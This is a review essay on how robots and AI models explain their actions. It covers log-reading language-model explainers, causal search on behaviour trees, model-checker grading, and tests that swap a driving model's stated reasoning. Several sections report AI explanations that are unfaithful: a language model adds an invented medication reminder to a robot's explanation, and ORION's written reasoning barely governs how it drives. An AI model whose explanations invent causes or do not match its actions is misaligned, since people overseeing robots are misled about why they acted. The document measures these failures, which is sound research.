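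GPT-4o wrote the example answers from the logs, and Scheltinga checked them for errors. This limits what Mistral could learn about causes. When a log contains only "Failed to get a plan", GPT-4o has no way to find out why, so it must either write that the cause is unknown or guess. A model trained on such answers learns to do the same. Few of the 14 questions were about causes. Only "Why were one or more paths not feasible?" begins with "why", and most of the others are about facts such as how many waypoints the robot received.

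Three language models, including GPT-4o, rated the answers from 1 to 7. The original answers averaged 6.51 for accuracy, meaning agreement with the log, and medium-length versions rewritten for experts averaged 6.75. The 17 roboticists rated five pairs of answers. Their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the two answers in any pair, but they often found the rewritten versions clearer.

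These comparisons test the rewriting rather than the fine-tuning, because the original answers also came from the fine-tuned model. Scheltinga and Pek published the only comparison of answers before and after fine-tuning, which used GPT-3.5 and covered ten questions about one log. The fine-tuned answers referred to specific messages more often, which made them easier to check. The Delft work gives good reasons to adapt explanations to their readers, but little evidence that fine-tuning makes a model leave out fewer causes.

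### Reading the data or remembering the task

A language model's training data includes a lot of text about robots that avoid obstacles, so the model could produce a sensible explanation of a detour without using the log. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, presented at a workshop in August 2026, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tested for this by disguising a familiar task.

The task was Lunar Lander, a simple simulation that researchers often use to train and compare learning programs. A program has to land a spacecraft between two markers by firing one of three engines or none. Eight numbers describe the craft at each moment, including its position, speed, angle and whether each leg touches the ground. The researchers collected 44 failed landings and asked three language models to explain why each one failed. They gave the models the final stretch of each landing, for example the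 last 50 steps, with the eight numbers, the action and the reward at every step. The disguised version used the same failures, but the researchers reversed the way the prompt presented the craft's state and removed every mention of Lunar Lander.

GPT-5 graded each explanation's correctness against a human-written one. Under the disguise, correctness fell for GPT-5 and for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, but rose for DeepSeek-R1. On the other measures, such as helpfulness and coherence, GPT-5 and Llama scored about the same as before or higher, so a test of helpfulness alone would have missed their decline in correctness.

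Suntharamoorthy and colleagues think this pattern fits the idea that GPT-5 and Llama relied partly on memory, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the data. But the name "Lunar Lander" also tells the reader that the craft is supposed to land gently and upright, and an engineer given the same numbers without the name might also make more mistakes. A fall in correctness could therefore mean that the models relied on memory instead of the data, or that they needed the name to interpret the data. The differences were modest, and Suntharamoorthy and colleagues doubt that their disguise fully hid the task. GPT-5 also graded its own explanations, although a bias towards its own work would probably have affected both versions.

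A more direct test would change the log so that the usual explanation is false. For the hospital robot, an experimenter could take a log in which a detection precedes a detour and replace the detection with a closure by the fleet manager. If the explainer's output were still that somebody was in corridor A, it would be based on what usually happens rather than on the log.

### HEXAR: explanations checked against a known cause

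Measuring how often an explainer finds the right cause requires knowing the cause. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) knew it because they made a robot go wrong on purpose. They used a real TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, as a home assistant in a studio apartment. It could drive between rooms, speak, ask people for help and recommend a pizza, and a planner broke each request into steps.

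HEXAR gives each of these five parts its own explainer:

- For driving, a language model reads Nav2's log, after software has removed repetitive and irrelevant messages. Its prompt includes a long list of example problems that such logs can reveal.
- For planning, a language model reads the person's request, the plan and the status of each step.
- For asking people for help, a causal model works out what would have had to be different for the robot to succeed.
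- For speech, a template reports that the robot ran out of time to finish its sentence.
- For pizza, a method called LIME ranks the ingredients by how much they influenced the recommendation.

When someone asks a question, a selector chooses one explainer. If a step has failed, it chooses that step's explainer, and if the plan was invalid, it chooses the planner's. Otherwise, a language model chooses the explainer based on the question.

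Love and colleagues created 20 scenarios by putting obstacles in the robot's way, changing its settings and giving it faulty plans, and wrote a short description of the true cause in each. In one scenario, which closely resembles the hospital case, moving obstacles force the robot to change its path. The researchers recorded each scenario with three different instructions and asked three questions about each recording, for a total of 180 combinations. The questions ranged from "What happened?" to "Why did it take you so long?" and were much less leading than the León group's question about obstacles.

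HEXAR was compared with two alternatives. One was a single language model that received all the logs and settings at once, much like the León system. The other ran all five of HEXAR's explainers and had a language model combine their answers. Every version used Phi-4, which is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

Three of the researchers independently graded all 540 explanations without knowing which system had produced them. They recorded whether each explanation contained the true root cause and whether it contained anything false. They disagreed on about 1% of the grades.

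| | HEXAR | Single model | All five explainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Contained a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Contained the root cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time to answer | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

Combining all five explainers found the cause almost as often as HEXAR did, but the separate score for false statements showed that a quarter of the combined version's explanations contained both the cause and something untrue. In one case, the robot couldn't drive because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR's explanation gave only that cause, while the combined version's also falsely claimed that the robot's plan had been wrong. Love and colleagues attribute such errors to irrelevant information from the other explainers. This suggests that giving a language model more material to prevent omissions can introduce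 false statements.

In this test, the single model missed the root cause in 27% of cases, and roughly three-quarters of those explanations contained a false statement. Of all its explanations, 28% contained a false statement, including 7% (73 − 66) that also gave the cause and 21% that did not. Only about 6% left out the cause but contained nothing untrue, like "I took the best available route." These incomplete explanations may still be harder to catch in practice, because an engineer who checks each sentence against the log will find nothing wrong with them.

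HEXAR's selector chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the remaining case, the planner had left out a step, and someone asked, "Why didn't you go to the living room?" The selector chose the explainer for driving, which replied that it didn't have enough information. This reply didn't mislead anyone, but it left out the cause, which the planner's explainer could have found. A log search can fail in a similar way by missing a message that is in the log.

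HEXAR's overall lead is weaker evidence of how well it explains a detour. Its clearest advantage over the single model was in explanations about asking people for help, where it used a causal model. For driving, both systems relied on a language model reading logs, and the single model was competitive.

### What a known cause can establish

Tests like HEXAR's are stronger evidence than ratings because the experimenters caused the failure themselves, so they know its cause. The tests also vary the cause, so an explainer that always blamed an obstacle would be right in only a few of the 20 scenarios.

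It would still pass the one about moving obstacles. None of the scenarios puts an obstacle in plain view and then changes the robot's route for another reason, so a system that has learned to connect detours with obstacles could get full marks without establishing what caused this detour. Adding a scenario with the fleet manager's closure would reveal this flaw. HEXAR's explainers were also written using a list of likely problems, so the test doesn't measure how it would handle a problem nobody had anticipated.

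The experimenters chose what to count as the root cause. To make the robot run out of time while speaking, they shortened its time limit. The scenario's description includes only the timeout, and HEXAR's template would report the same thing. But the robot would normally have finished the sentence, so the shorter limit made this run different. A technician would need to know about that change, just as she would need to know that somebody had raised the planner's penalty for people.

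Recording a single root cause becomes a bigger problem when several causes act together. Suppose experimenters put a person in corridor A without knowing that a cleaner has marked a wet-floor zone there, and the costs are the same as before, 100 for the person and 50 for the zone. They would record "person in corridor A" as the cause. An explanation that mentioned only the person would get full marks, while one that mentioned only the floor would score zero for the root cause and might also be counted as false, even though either the person or the zone alone would have been enough to send the robot down B.

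Experimenters could find this out with three more runs, in which corridor A contains only the person, only the wet floor, or neither. If the robot takes B in both of the first two runs, either factor was enough. If it takes A in both, both factors were needed. The run with neither shows whether something else was keeping the robot out of A. These runs can't distinguish a program that adds up penalties for the two hazards from one that checks for wet floors first and reads the scanner only if the floor is dry, so the experimenters would have to inspect the program itself to tell which it is.

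With the true causes established, they could grade an explanation on two proportions:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{true causes stated}}{\text{all true causes}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{true causes stated}}{\text{all causes stated}}$$

"My scanner reported a person" would score ½ for completeness and 1 for precision. An explanation that listed the person, the wet floor and a low battery would score 1 for completeness and ⅔ for precision. Neither score measures how the causes combine, which the nurse needs to know before she sends the next robot. "There was a person and a wet floor in corridor A" scores 1 on both, but it doesn't tell her whether the corridor will be usable once the person leaves. If the explanation added "Either one would have been enough", she would know that the corridor will still be unusable then.

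## Explanations computed from an explicit causal model

The language models in HEXAR had to infer the cause of a failure from a log. When a robot's decisions come from a program that engineers can rerun, software can instead calculate the cause by changing a fact about the situation and running the program again.

Behaviour trees suit this approach because their structure already shows which checks lead to which actions. In *Building The Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, Han, Giger and colleagues (2021) sorted the nodes of a tree into goals, subgoals, steps and actions so that software could answer questions about them. They tried this on a gearbox-kitting task and a taxi simulation. When asked "Why are you doing this?", their software names a node higher in the tree. The hospital robot in corridor B would therefore answer something like "to deliver to the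 ward". This gives the purpose of the trip, but the nurse wants to know why the robot avoided corridor A, and the software wasn't designed to explain things that didn't happen.

Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, developed a method that can answer her.

### Searching a small tree by hand

Suppose the hospital robot chooses its route with a tree of five nodes:

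- Choose a route (fallback)
  - Use corridor A (sequence)
    - Path clear?
    - Drive down A
  - Drive down B

A fallback node tries its children from left to right until one succeeds. A sequence node runs its children in the same order but stops when one fails. "Path clear?" fails if the scanner reports a person in corridor A ($D = 1$). The sequence stops before "Drive down A" and returns failure, so the fallback moves on to "Drive down B".

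The method has five steps:

1. While the robot runs, the software records every change to its variables and the result of every node.
2. It builds a causal model from the tree. Each node gets one variable for whether it ran and another for what it returned. A node that can choose between several actions also gets a variable for its choice.
3. It adds what the designers know, such as which variables each node reads and changes. Here, they tell it that "Path clear?" reads $D$.
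4. When somebody asks a question, it sets the model to the recorded values at the moment in question.
5. It forces variables to other values, one at a time, and recalculates everything that depends on them. Any change that produces the alternative the person asked about becomes an explanation.

Let $r$ be the result of "Path clear?" and let $E_A = 1$ if "Drive down A" runs. When the check runs, the model contains

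$$r = \begin{cases} \text{success} & \text{if } D = 0 \\ \text{failure} & \text{if } D = 1 \end{cases} \qquad E_A = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r = \text{success} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The nurse's question "why B and not A?" becomes "why is $E_A$ 0 and not 1?" Only five variables can affect $E_A$, so the software ignores the rest, including everything about "Drive down B".

| Forced change | Result of the check | Does the robot take A? |
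|---|---|---|
| The scanner reports nobody | Success | Yes |
| The check succeeds | Success | Yes |
| The check doesn't run | None | No |
| The sequence doesn't run | None | No |
| The fallback doesn't run | None | No |

The search returns two explanations. One is that the scanner reported a person, and without that report the robot would have taken A. The other is that the check failed, which is also true but gives the nurse much less information. The method doesn't rank them, so a designer has to decide which one the robot gives.

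This choice is harder if "Path clear?" also fails when there is a wet-floor zone in corridor A, and both the zone and the person are present. Removing only one of them still leaves the check failing. The search could find that removing both works, but it tries pairs of changes only when no single change works. Forcing the check to succeed is a single change that works, so the search stops there and returns only "the check failed", without the person or the wet floor.

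The nurse can learn both causes by asking why the check failed. This time no single change would make the check pass, so the software tries pairs of changes and returns the person and the wet floor together, as Halpern's modified definition would. Love and colleagues intended people to ask follow-up questions like this, and their method can also trace a cause back to an earlier run of the tree. A robot that answers only one question would leave out both causes.

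### A perfect score and what produced it

Love and colleagues tested the search on randomly generated trees. They ran each tree, changed one starting variable and ran it again. When the behaviour differed, the software had to explain the first difference, and it passed if its explanations included the changed variable. The behaviour differed in 687 of 1,800 comparisons. The search found the changed variable in all 687 and never took more than 0.4 seconds.

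They repeated the test with a simulated robot that leads people through a memory exercise. Its tree had 33 nodes, and the resulting causal model had 177 variables. The planted causes were traits of the simulated user, such as high frustration or no attention. The robot behaved differently in 196 of 200 comparisons, and the search again found every cause, taking 0.52 seconds on average.

The perfect score was to be expected, because the planted change was the only difference between the two runs. Undoing it in the model has to restore the original behaviour as long as the model matches the simulation, and it did match because the researchers supplied the rules for both. The test is a good check that the software works as designed, but it doesn't test what happens when the model is wrong.

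The score also doesn't penalise long lists of explanations. In the memory exercise, the search returned an average of 9.7 per question and once returned 37. Each was a valid counterfactual within the model, but 37 are too many for a nurse to listen to.

Love and colleagues gave the same information to two language models, Phi-4 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and asked each for either one reason or several.

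| | Found the planted cause | Runs citing a variable that didn't exist | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal search | 100% | None | 0.52 s |
| Phi-4, one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 | 2.35 s |
| Phi-4, several reasons | 20% | 161 of 195 | 4.33 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 | 14.34 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, several reasons | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.81 s |

The first column is unfair to a model that could give only one reason, because it might have named a valid cause other than the planted one. If any reason on the search's own list counts as correct, DeepSeek-R1's single reasons score 59%, still far behind. Both models were small, and each had to process a long raw record in a single prompt. Phi-4 did much better in HEXAR, on a different task, where it read filtered logs from one component at a time. Love and colleagues acknowledge that dividing up the work might help, but they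 expect models to keep inventing details.

### Learning the model from simulated failures

A behaviour tree links checks to actions, but it contains nothing about physical causes, such as why one cube falls off another. In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) had a robot learn such causes by practising in simulation.

They simulated 20,000 attempts to stack one cube on another, with random values for the sideways offset, the forward or backward offset, the drop height and the colours. Because the values were random, a link between height and success couldn't be due to some third factor that affected both. An algorithm then worked out which variables affected the result. It connected both offsets and the height to success and correctly left out the colours.

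The result is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its direct causes. After a failure, the software starts from what the robot did and searches outwards, moving one variable at each step to a neighbouring range of values. It stops at the first combination with a predicted chance of success above 80%. The explanation is the difference between that combination and what the robot did.

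In one example, the robot drops a cube from 5 cm with a sideways offset of 1.5 cm, which gives it a 58% chance of staying on. Lowering the drop by one range raises the chance to 91%, so the robot explains that it stacked the cube "too high". But moving the cube one range closer to the centre would also have been enough. The robot mentions whichever of these changes its search tries first, so the order in which the programmer listed the variables determines which cause it leaves out.

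The probabilities also weaken the claim that height caused the failure. The same drop would succeed 58% of the time, and a lower drop could still fail. The model supports the claim that the height made failure more likely, which is weaker than "I failed because I stacked it too high."

Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro compared the network's predictions with 180 real attempts on each of two robots. On their measure of agreement between predicted and actual success rates, the network scored 71% for one robot and 69% for the other. They illustrated the explanations with examples but didn't test them against known causes.

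A second task shows how a missing variable could produce a wrong explanation. The robot dropped a tennis ball into a bowl, into a glass or onto a plate, and the ball stayed on the real plate much less often than the network predicted. The researchers suggest that the real plate, unlike the simulated ones, may not have been perfectly flat. Flatness wasn't a variable in the network, so if a bump made the ball roll off, the search could only produce an explanation based on other variables. In one of the published examples, the explanation is that the plate was too small.

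### Recording causes as they happen

Another option is to record each cause when it takes effect. *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (Galeas, Bensch and colleagues, 2025) does this for a robot intended for retirement homes. Whenever the robot's behaviour tree triggers a change in behaviour, the software adds a row to a table with the time, the effect and the conditions that led to it. In one row, the robot starts to offer Jose the lunch menu because it has detected him, he hasn't ordered yet and it isn't time for therapy. Each condition links to the earlier row that recorded it, so the software could follow a chain of causes backwards, but the current version reports only the direct causes.

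This avoids the guesswork of reading an ordinary log, which lists events in order without recording which caused which. In the corridor example, the program itself would write a row giving "Path clear? failed" or "person detected" as the cause of the detour, so nobody would have to reconstruct the situation later. But the table contains no counterfactuals, so it can't show whether the robot would still have taken B without the person.

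Errors can also arise when the software produces an answer from the table. It chooses the most recent matching row, so a nurse who asks in the afternoon about a detour that morning could hear about a later one. When it finds no matching row, it may make a claim the table doesn't support. Asked "Why were you interacting with Pedro?", the system found no matching row and answered "The robot has not seen the person". But the software might have misread the question or failed to record the meeting.

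A language model then rewrites the recorded cause for a resident, relative or technician. Galeas and colleagues say that their approach keeps the facts correct while varying the language, but one of their examples contradicts this. The recorded explanation was that the robot had finished a request and was moving to random places in search of something to do. The version for a relative said that it was looking for ways to help her father, "perhaps by reminding him of his medication schedule". The recorded explanation did not mention medication. Of 30 participants, 87% preferred this less faithful version to the two that left out the invented detail.

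### When the cause is outside the model

Love and colleagues argue that explanations should be correct, and that a causal search provides this correctness where a language model can't. But they acknowledge that the search's explanations are "limited by the accuracy and completeness of the model". For example, if the designers forget to list a variable that a node changes, the search can't find any cause that works through that variable.

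Suppose nobody is in corridor A, but a smear on the scanner's lens causes the robot to detect a person there. The corridor tree still receives $D = 1$, so the search returns the same explanation as when a visitor was standing there: "My scanner reported a person in A. If it hadn't, I would have taken A." This explanation is faithful to the tree, and "my scanner reported" allows for a mistake. But it omits the smear, which is a but-for cause of the detour, and gives no sign that a cause is missing. If the nurse asks why the scanner reported a person, the search looks for variables that affect $D$, finds none and returns an empty list.

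A busy network could also have delivered the detection three seconds after a visitor had left the corridor. Or the detector might be a neural network that reports a person whenever its confidence is at least 0.5, and it gave a linen trolley 0.52. With a threshold of 0.6, the robot would have taken A. If the lens is dirty, the nurse should have it cleaned. A technician should check the network if the detection was late, and the threshold if the detector mistook a trolley for a person. All three cases reach the tree as $D = 1$, so they produce the same explanation.

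A larger model can replace an incomplete explanation with a false one if its equations describe how the robot is supposed to work. Designers might add a variable $P$ for whether a person is present, with the equation $D = P$. If the software then infers $P$ from the detection, it sets $P$ to 1 on the day of the smear. The search finds that the robot would have taken A if $P$ had been 0, so the robot explains that there was a person in the corridor, although nobody was there.

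### Widening the model or admitting where it ends

An obvious response is to add the missing components. If $c$ is the detector's confidence and $\theta$ is its threshold, the designers can replace the bare detection with

$$D = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \geq \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The search can now find that the robot would have taken A with a threshold of 0.6, which is what the technician needs. But the technician still can't learn from the model why the confidence was 0.52, because that depends on the image and on the many numbers inside the network, and no designer can write a short list of meaningful variables for those.

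Larger models also take longer to search. With $N$ variables and $R$ alternative values for each, the number of ways to change $k$ variables at once is

$$\binom{N}{k} R^k$$

The 177 variables in the memory exercise, with three alternatives each, allow 531 single changes but 140,184 pairs. At the speed Love and colleagues reported, about 1.6 milliseconds per change, trying every pair would take nearly four minutes. Most questions involve fewer variables, but overdetermined cases require testing pairs.

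Noise is another difficulty, because the search assumes that the same situation always produces the same result. A scanner may detect a person in one sweep and miss them in the next. *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2026), by the same researchers, describes work on causal explanations that account for noise and uncertainty and cover a robot's beliefs as well as its decisions. A model that distinguished "the robot believed there was a person" from "there was a person" would avoid the false explanation above.

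Software can also monitor the assumptions that a model depends on, as LeMasurier and colleagues did for the screw-fetching robot. A lens check could have caught the smear. In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2024) propose explanations based on a robot's assessment of its own proficiency. They present these partly as a supplement to the kind of explanation the hospital robot gives, that its policy is the best option available. Monitoring helps only with problems that somebody anticipated. A designer who didn't think of dirty lenses when choosing the variables probably won't write a check for them either.

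The easier response is for the robot to say where its model ends. The software can already identify this point, because the variables there have no causes in the model. Whenever an explanation ends at one of them, the robot could add "I don't know why my scanner reported this." The nurse would then know to check the scanner next. She might stop listening if she heard this after every detour, so the robot could save it for her follow-up question, which would otherwise return an empty list.

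Galeas and colleagues came close to doing this. Their table leaves the cause of a detection blank because it depends on conditions outside the program. But when asked "Why did you detect Jose?", the robot answered that he was in front of it, the light was good enough and his face was in its database. Since these reasons aren't in the table, they appear to come from text that the developers wrote in advance, which describes how a detection normally happens. If the robot had mistaken Alberto for Jose, it could have given the same three reasons, and the first would have been false.

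### Exact answers from a model checker

Researchers can also use explicit models to grade other explainers. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests language models on questions whose exact answers can be calculated by a probabilistic model checker. This tool takes a complete description of a task and calculates the probability of an event, such as reaching a goal.

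The description lists every possible state, the actions available in each and the probability of every result. If $V(s')$ is the best achievable chance of reaching the goal from state $s'$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s, a) = \sum_{s'} P(s, a, s')\, V(s')$$

where $P(s, a, s')$ is the probability that the action leads to $s'$. Suppose corridor A gets the robot to the ward on time with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise leads to a jam, from which it still has a 0.5 chance. Its value is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. If corridor B has a value of 0.95, B is the better choice, and an explainer that recommends A is wrong. Nobody has to judge its wording.

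Gross and Spieker used seven simulated tasks, including a slippery grid, the river-crossing puzzle with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, a job-scheduling problem and a dam. They asked ten kinds of question, for example which action was best, which of two states was safer and whether every successful route had to pass through a certain state. They also selected cases that were likely to be hard, such as those with nearly tied values. The largest gap was between Qwen3.5, a model that reasons step by step, and a very small one:

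| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.70 |
| Random answers | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.43 |

Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river crossing but 0.59 on job scheduling. The river crossing is a famous puzzle, so the model may have partly relied on memory, as Suntharamoorthy and colleagues suspected with Lunar Lander. Some of the detailed scores also look unreliable because they probably depend on very few cases. On several questions with two possible answers, even random answers scored exactly 0 or 1, which would be extremely unlikely across 20 separate cases.

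The answers are exact, but they are about the task and not about why a particular robot acted. If a robot took corridor B because a fleet manager had closed A, and B also happened to be the better route, an explainer would pass by answering "I took the best available route". Gross and Spieker acknowledge that they test faithfulness to optimal behaviour. They argue that an explainer that fails such questions can't faithfully explain any robot working on the task. This seems too strong, because the search on the corridor tree finds the detection without any information about which route is better. Their argument applies better to a language model that has to work out the consequences of an action for itself.

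They also say a model checker could analyse one fixed way of choosing actions in the same manner. That would be closer to what the nurse needs, but they haven't tested explainers on such questions.

A physical robot rarely comes with the complete description that exact grading requires. If Corridor A is 20 m long and 2 m wide, it has 16,000 cells of 5 cm by 5 cm. With 16 possible headings, the robot alone can be in 256,000 states. Adding one person who can stand in any cell raises the total to about 4.1 billion, and a second person raises it to about 66 trillion. Engineers can reduce the number of states by using larger cells, but the description may then fail to distinguish a person who leaves just enough room to pass from one who blocks the way.

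The probabilities are a bigger problem than the number of states. Somebody has to estimate how often visitors step aside or the scanner mistakes a trolley for a person, and the model checker's answer is exact only for those estimates. The tennis balls that rolled off the real plate show how far a simulated task can differ from the physical one.

Explanations of how the robot chooses between corridors are much easier to grade. The corridor tree has two yes-or-no variables, one for the person and one for the wet floor, so software can run all four possible situations. Engineers could therefore grade explanations of the tree exactly, including those written by a language model, and keep physical experiments for the scanner.

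## Tests that change the stated reasoning

A hospital robot that runs on a vision-language-action model has no corridor tree for engineers to search, but it may produce stated reasoning. When the robot writes "person ahead, use the other corridor" and then turns into corridor B, the turn may not depend on those words, even though they seem to give the nurse the explanation she needs.

To test whether the written reasoning affects the robot's movement, an experimenter can stop the network after it writes the reasoning, replace the text with "corridor clear, go straight on", and let the network choose a movement with the same image and instruction. If the robot now drives into A, the new text affected its movement.

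### The replacement and its control

The effect of a replacement is the difference between two average actions:

$$\text{effect} = E[a \mid x,\ do(T = t')] - E[a \mid x,\ do(T = t)]$$

Here $a$ is the action, such as the distance the robot plans to cover in the next two seconds, and $x$ is the scene and the instruction. The network's own text is $t$ and the replacement is $t'$. $do(T = t')$ means that the experimenter set the text to $t'$ herself, just as she could set the detection to 0 in the corridor equations. The formula uses averages because many of these networks generate movements from random numbers, so the same image and text can lead to slightly different actions. If the robot plans to cover 1.0 m on average with its own text and 1.6 m with the replacement, the effect is 0.6 m.

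Inserting text could also disturb the network, whatever the words mean. The software has to convert the words into the network's numerical codes, put them in the right place and rebuild the internal state that the movement depends on. A mistake in any of these steps could change the action. As a control, researchers can remove the network's own text, reinsert it using the same steps and confirm that the action stays the same.

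Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber AV Labs call this control "selfsplice" in *VLADriveBench* (2026). They tested three driving models in the CARLA simulator. For two of the models, putting the text back left the planned path unchanged. For the third, the path shifted by less than 2 mm, probably because of rounding in the graphics processor.

A replacement that doesn't change the robot's action is harder to interpret. The person in corridor A is in both the camera image and the text, so the turn may be overdetermined, like the detour with both a person and a wet floor. If the person is removed from the text, the robot may still turn because of the image. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ran most of their replacements on empty roads, where they could insert text about a hazard without a real hazard also affecting the action.

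### What the driving models mentioned

Before changing any text, the researchers measured what the models wrote unprompted. ORION writes three answers at each step: a description of the scene, a list of the important objects and a recommended action. Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo v1.5 each write a single sentence. The two Alpamayo models share a design, but v1.5 has a stronger underlying model and more training data, and its developers trained it further to make its text and actions agree.

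Each simulated scenario contained one thing that mattered, such as a pedestrian or a stopped car, and no other traffic. Three language models read every text and decided by majority vote whether it named that thing. A person who labelled 200 of the texts independently agreed with them almost perfectly. The mention rate is the share of cases in which the text named the object that mattered:

| | Distance | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo v1.5 |
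|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the car's lane | Over 20 m | 38.5% | 71.1% | 75.9% |
| | 10 to 20 m | 25.4% | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| | Under 10 m | 100% | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Stopped car outside the lane | Over 20 m | 99.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| | 10 to 20 m | 100% | 56.9% | 71.7% |
| | Under 10 m | 90.7% | 84.5% | 81.7% |

At 10 to 20 m, ORION's text mentioned a pedestrian standing or walking in the lane 25.4% of the time. That rate doesn't show how often the text left out a cause, because the pedestrian may not yet have affected the car's action. The simulated cars had a top speed of 8.5 m/s, and from that speed a car 15 m from the pedestrian can still stop with moderate braking of 8.5² ÷ (2 × 15), or about 2.4 m/s². A text about keeping to the lane omitted a cause if the car was already slowing for the pedestrian, but not if the car had yet to respond.

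Still, distance alone can't explain why ORION mentioned the pedestrian less often at 10 to 20 m than from further away. In the same scenarios and at the same 10 to 20 m, 59.8% of its texts described an object or event that wasn't there, not counting an imaginary car that kept appearing at one fixed position. That is more than twice the share of texts that mentioned the pedestrian.

For the stopped car outside the lane, a falling mention rate may be a good sign. From a distance, the car might have been in the way. As the driving model approached, the car moved to the edge of the view and no longer mattered, and both Alpamayo models mentioned it less. Nguyen and colleagues call this a relevance filter. ORION kept mentioning the car almost every time. This gives it a higher rate, which would reach 100% for a text that listed everything in view, but tells a reader less about why ORION drove as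 it did.

The relevance filter doesn't fully explain the pattern, because both Alpamayo models mentioned the car more often again when it was within 10 m. At that distance, 34.5% of R1's texts and 21.7% of v1.5's contained a made-up detail, usually an action attributed to the stopped car, such as overtaking.

The mention rate also does not measure whether the mentions are accurate. Within 10 m of a red traffic light, ORION mentioned the light 85.5% of the time but gave the right colour in only 54.0% of those mentions.

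### Text that agrees with the action

Nguyen and colleagues next measured whether the text and the action agreed. A text such as "maintain speed" could mean holding a steady 8 m/s or pulling away from a near stop, so they gave each text and each action a set of possible meanings and counted the two as agreeing if their sets overlapped.

Suppose the car is travelling at 3 m/s and the recommendation in the text is to maintain speed. Because the car is well below cruising speed, this counts as a recommendation to accelerate. A target speed of 3.1 m/s agrees with the text, since it could count as maintaining speed or accelerating. A target speed of 2.9 m/s doesn't agree, since it could count as maintaining speed or slowing.

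ORION's text agreed with its actions in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance. The Alpamayo models did well far from the hazard but often much worse as they approached it. Alpamayo v1.5's actions agreed with its text only 13% of the time when it was 10 to 20 m from a stopped car blocking its lane. The researchers attribute the decline to the self-driving car slowing early, so that it was soon crawling while the text still called for it to slow down.

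The contrast was sharpest between 2 and 4 m/s. ORION's action matched its text 96.5% of the time when the text recommended accelerating and 85.7% when it recommended slowing. In the same range, the Alpamayo models held their speed in all but one of 4,542 measurements, whatever their text recommended.

ORION's closer agreement between text and action doesn't show that its text is more faithful, because the image could determine the text and the action separately. A red light could lead the network both to write "slow down" and to slow down, and the two would match even if the action didn't depend on the text.

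### Shuffled words and a repeated one

The replacements reversed the ranking. On an empty city street with a green light, Nguyen and colleagues inserted a text, generated by ORION itself, that made the car brake even though it described a clear road and recommended keeping the same speed. They also tried the same words in random order, the word "depicts" repeated to the same length, and texts written by hand to make the car stop. The table shows how each text changed the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds, averaged over runs from nine random seeds.

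| Inserted text | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|
| ORION's own text, put back | 0.00 m |
| The text that made it brake | −0.43 m |
| The same words in random order | −0.42 m |
| "Depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| Pedestrian blocking the lane, slow down and stop | +0.19 m |
| Red light, slow down and stop | +0.22 m |
| "Depicts", 3 times in each answer | +0.23 m |
| "Depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m |

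The effect persisted when the researchers shuffled the words so that they no longer formed sentences, and it nearly doubled when they repeated one word. Instructions to stop for a pedestrian or a red light made ORION plan to go further. When the researchers let the car drive with the pedestrian text inserted throughout, its average speed rose from 6.45 to 8.17 m/s.

Nguyen and colleagues describe ORION's reasoning as "epiphenomenal", meaning a by-product with no influence of its own. That is a little too strong, because the inserted text moved the planned path by up to several metres, although the text's meaning had no sensible influence. ORION seems to have learned to respond to particular words and to the length of the text, for reasons nobody can identify without examining its training data.

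This also shows why the test needs more than one comparison. If the researchers had compared ORION's ordinary text with only the first replacement, they would have seen the car slow down and might have concluded that ORION's reasoning guided its driving. Reinserting the original text rules out damage from the insertion, but ruling out an effect unrelated to the words' meaning requires shuffled or meaningless text.

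### Inserted hazards

Alpamayo v1.5's plans matched its text much more closely. On the same empty street, inserting the sentence "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened its planned movement over the next two seconds by 0.35 m. A similar sentence about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 m, and one about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.08 m.

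These changes added up when the car acted on them. After 5.9 seconds with the stationary-car sentence inserted at every step, the car was 20.1 m behind an undisturbed run (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 23.0 m). The pedestrian sentence left it 14.9 m behind. The sentence about accelerating made no measurable difference to the distance covered on this street, but it helped on a suburban route where v1.5 kept getting stuck while its text described imaginary speed bumps and animals. The car failed to finish that route in all four attempts without the inserted sentence, and finished every time with it.

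Actions depended on the meaning of the text only in the model whose text and actions agreed less. Agreement was therefore a poor guide to whether the text influenced the actions.

The older Alpamayo R1 shifted in the same directions but much less, by 4 to 7 cm. Nguyen and colleagues credit v1.5's extra training for the difference. This is plausible, but v1.5 also had a stronger underlying model and more data, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

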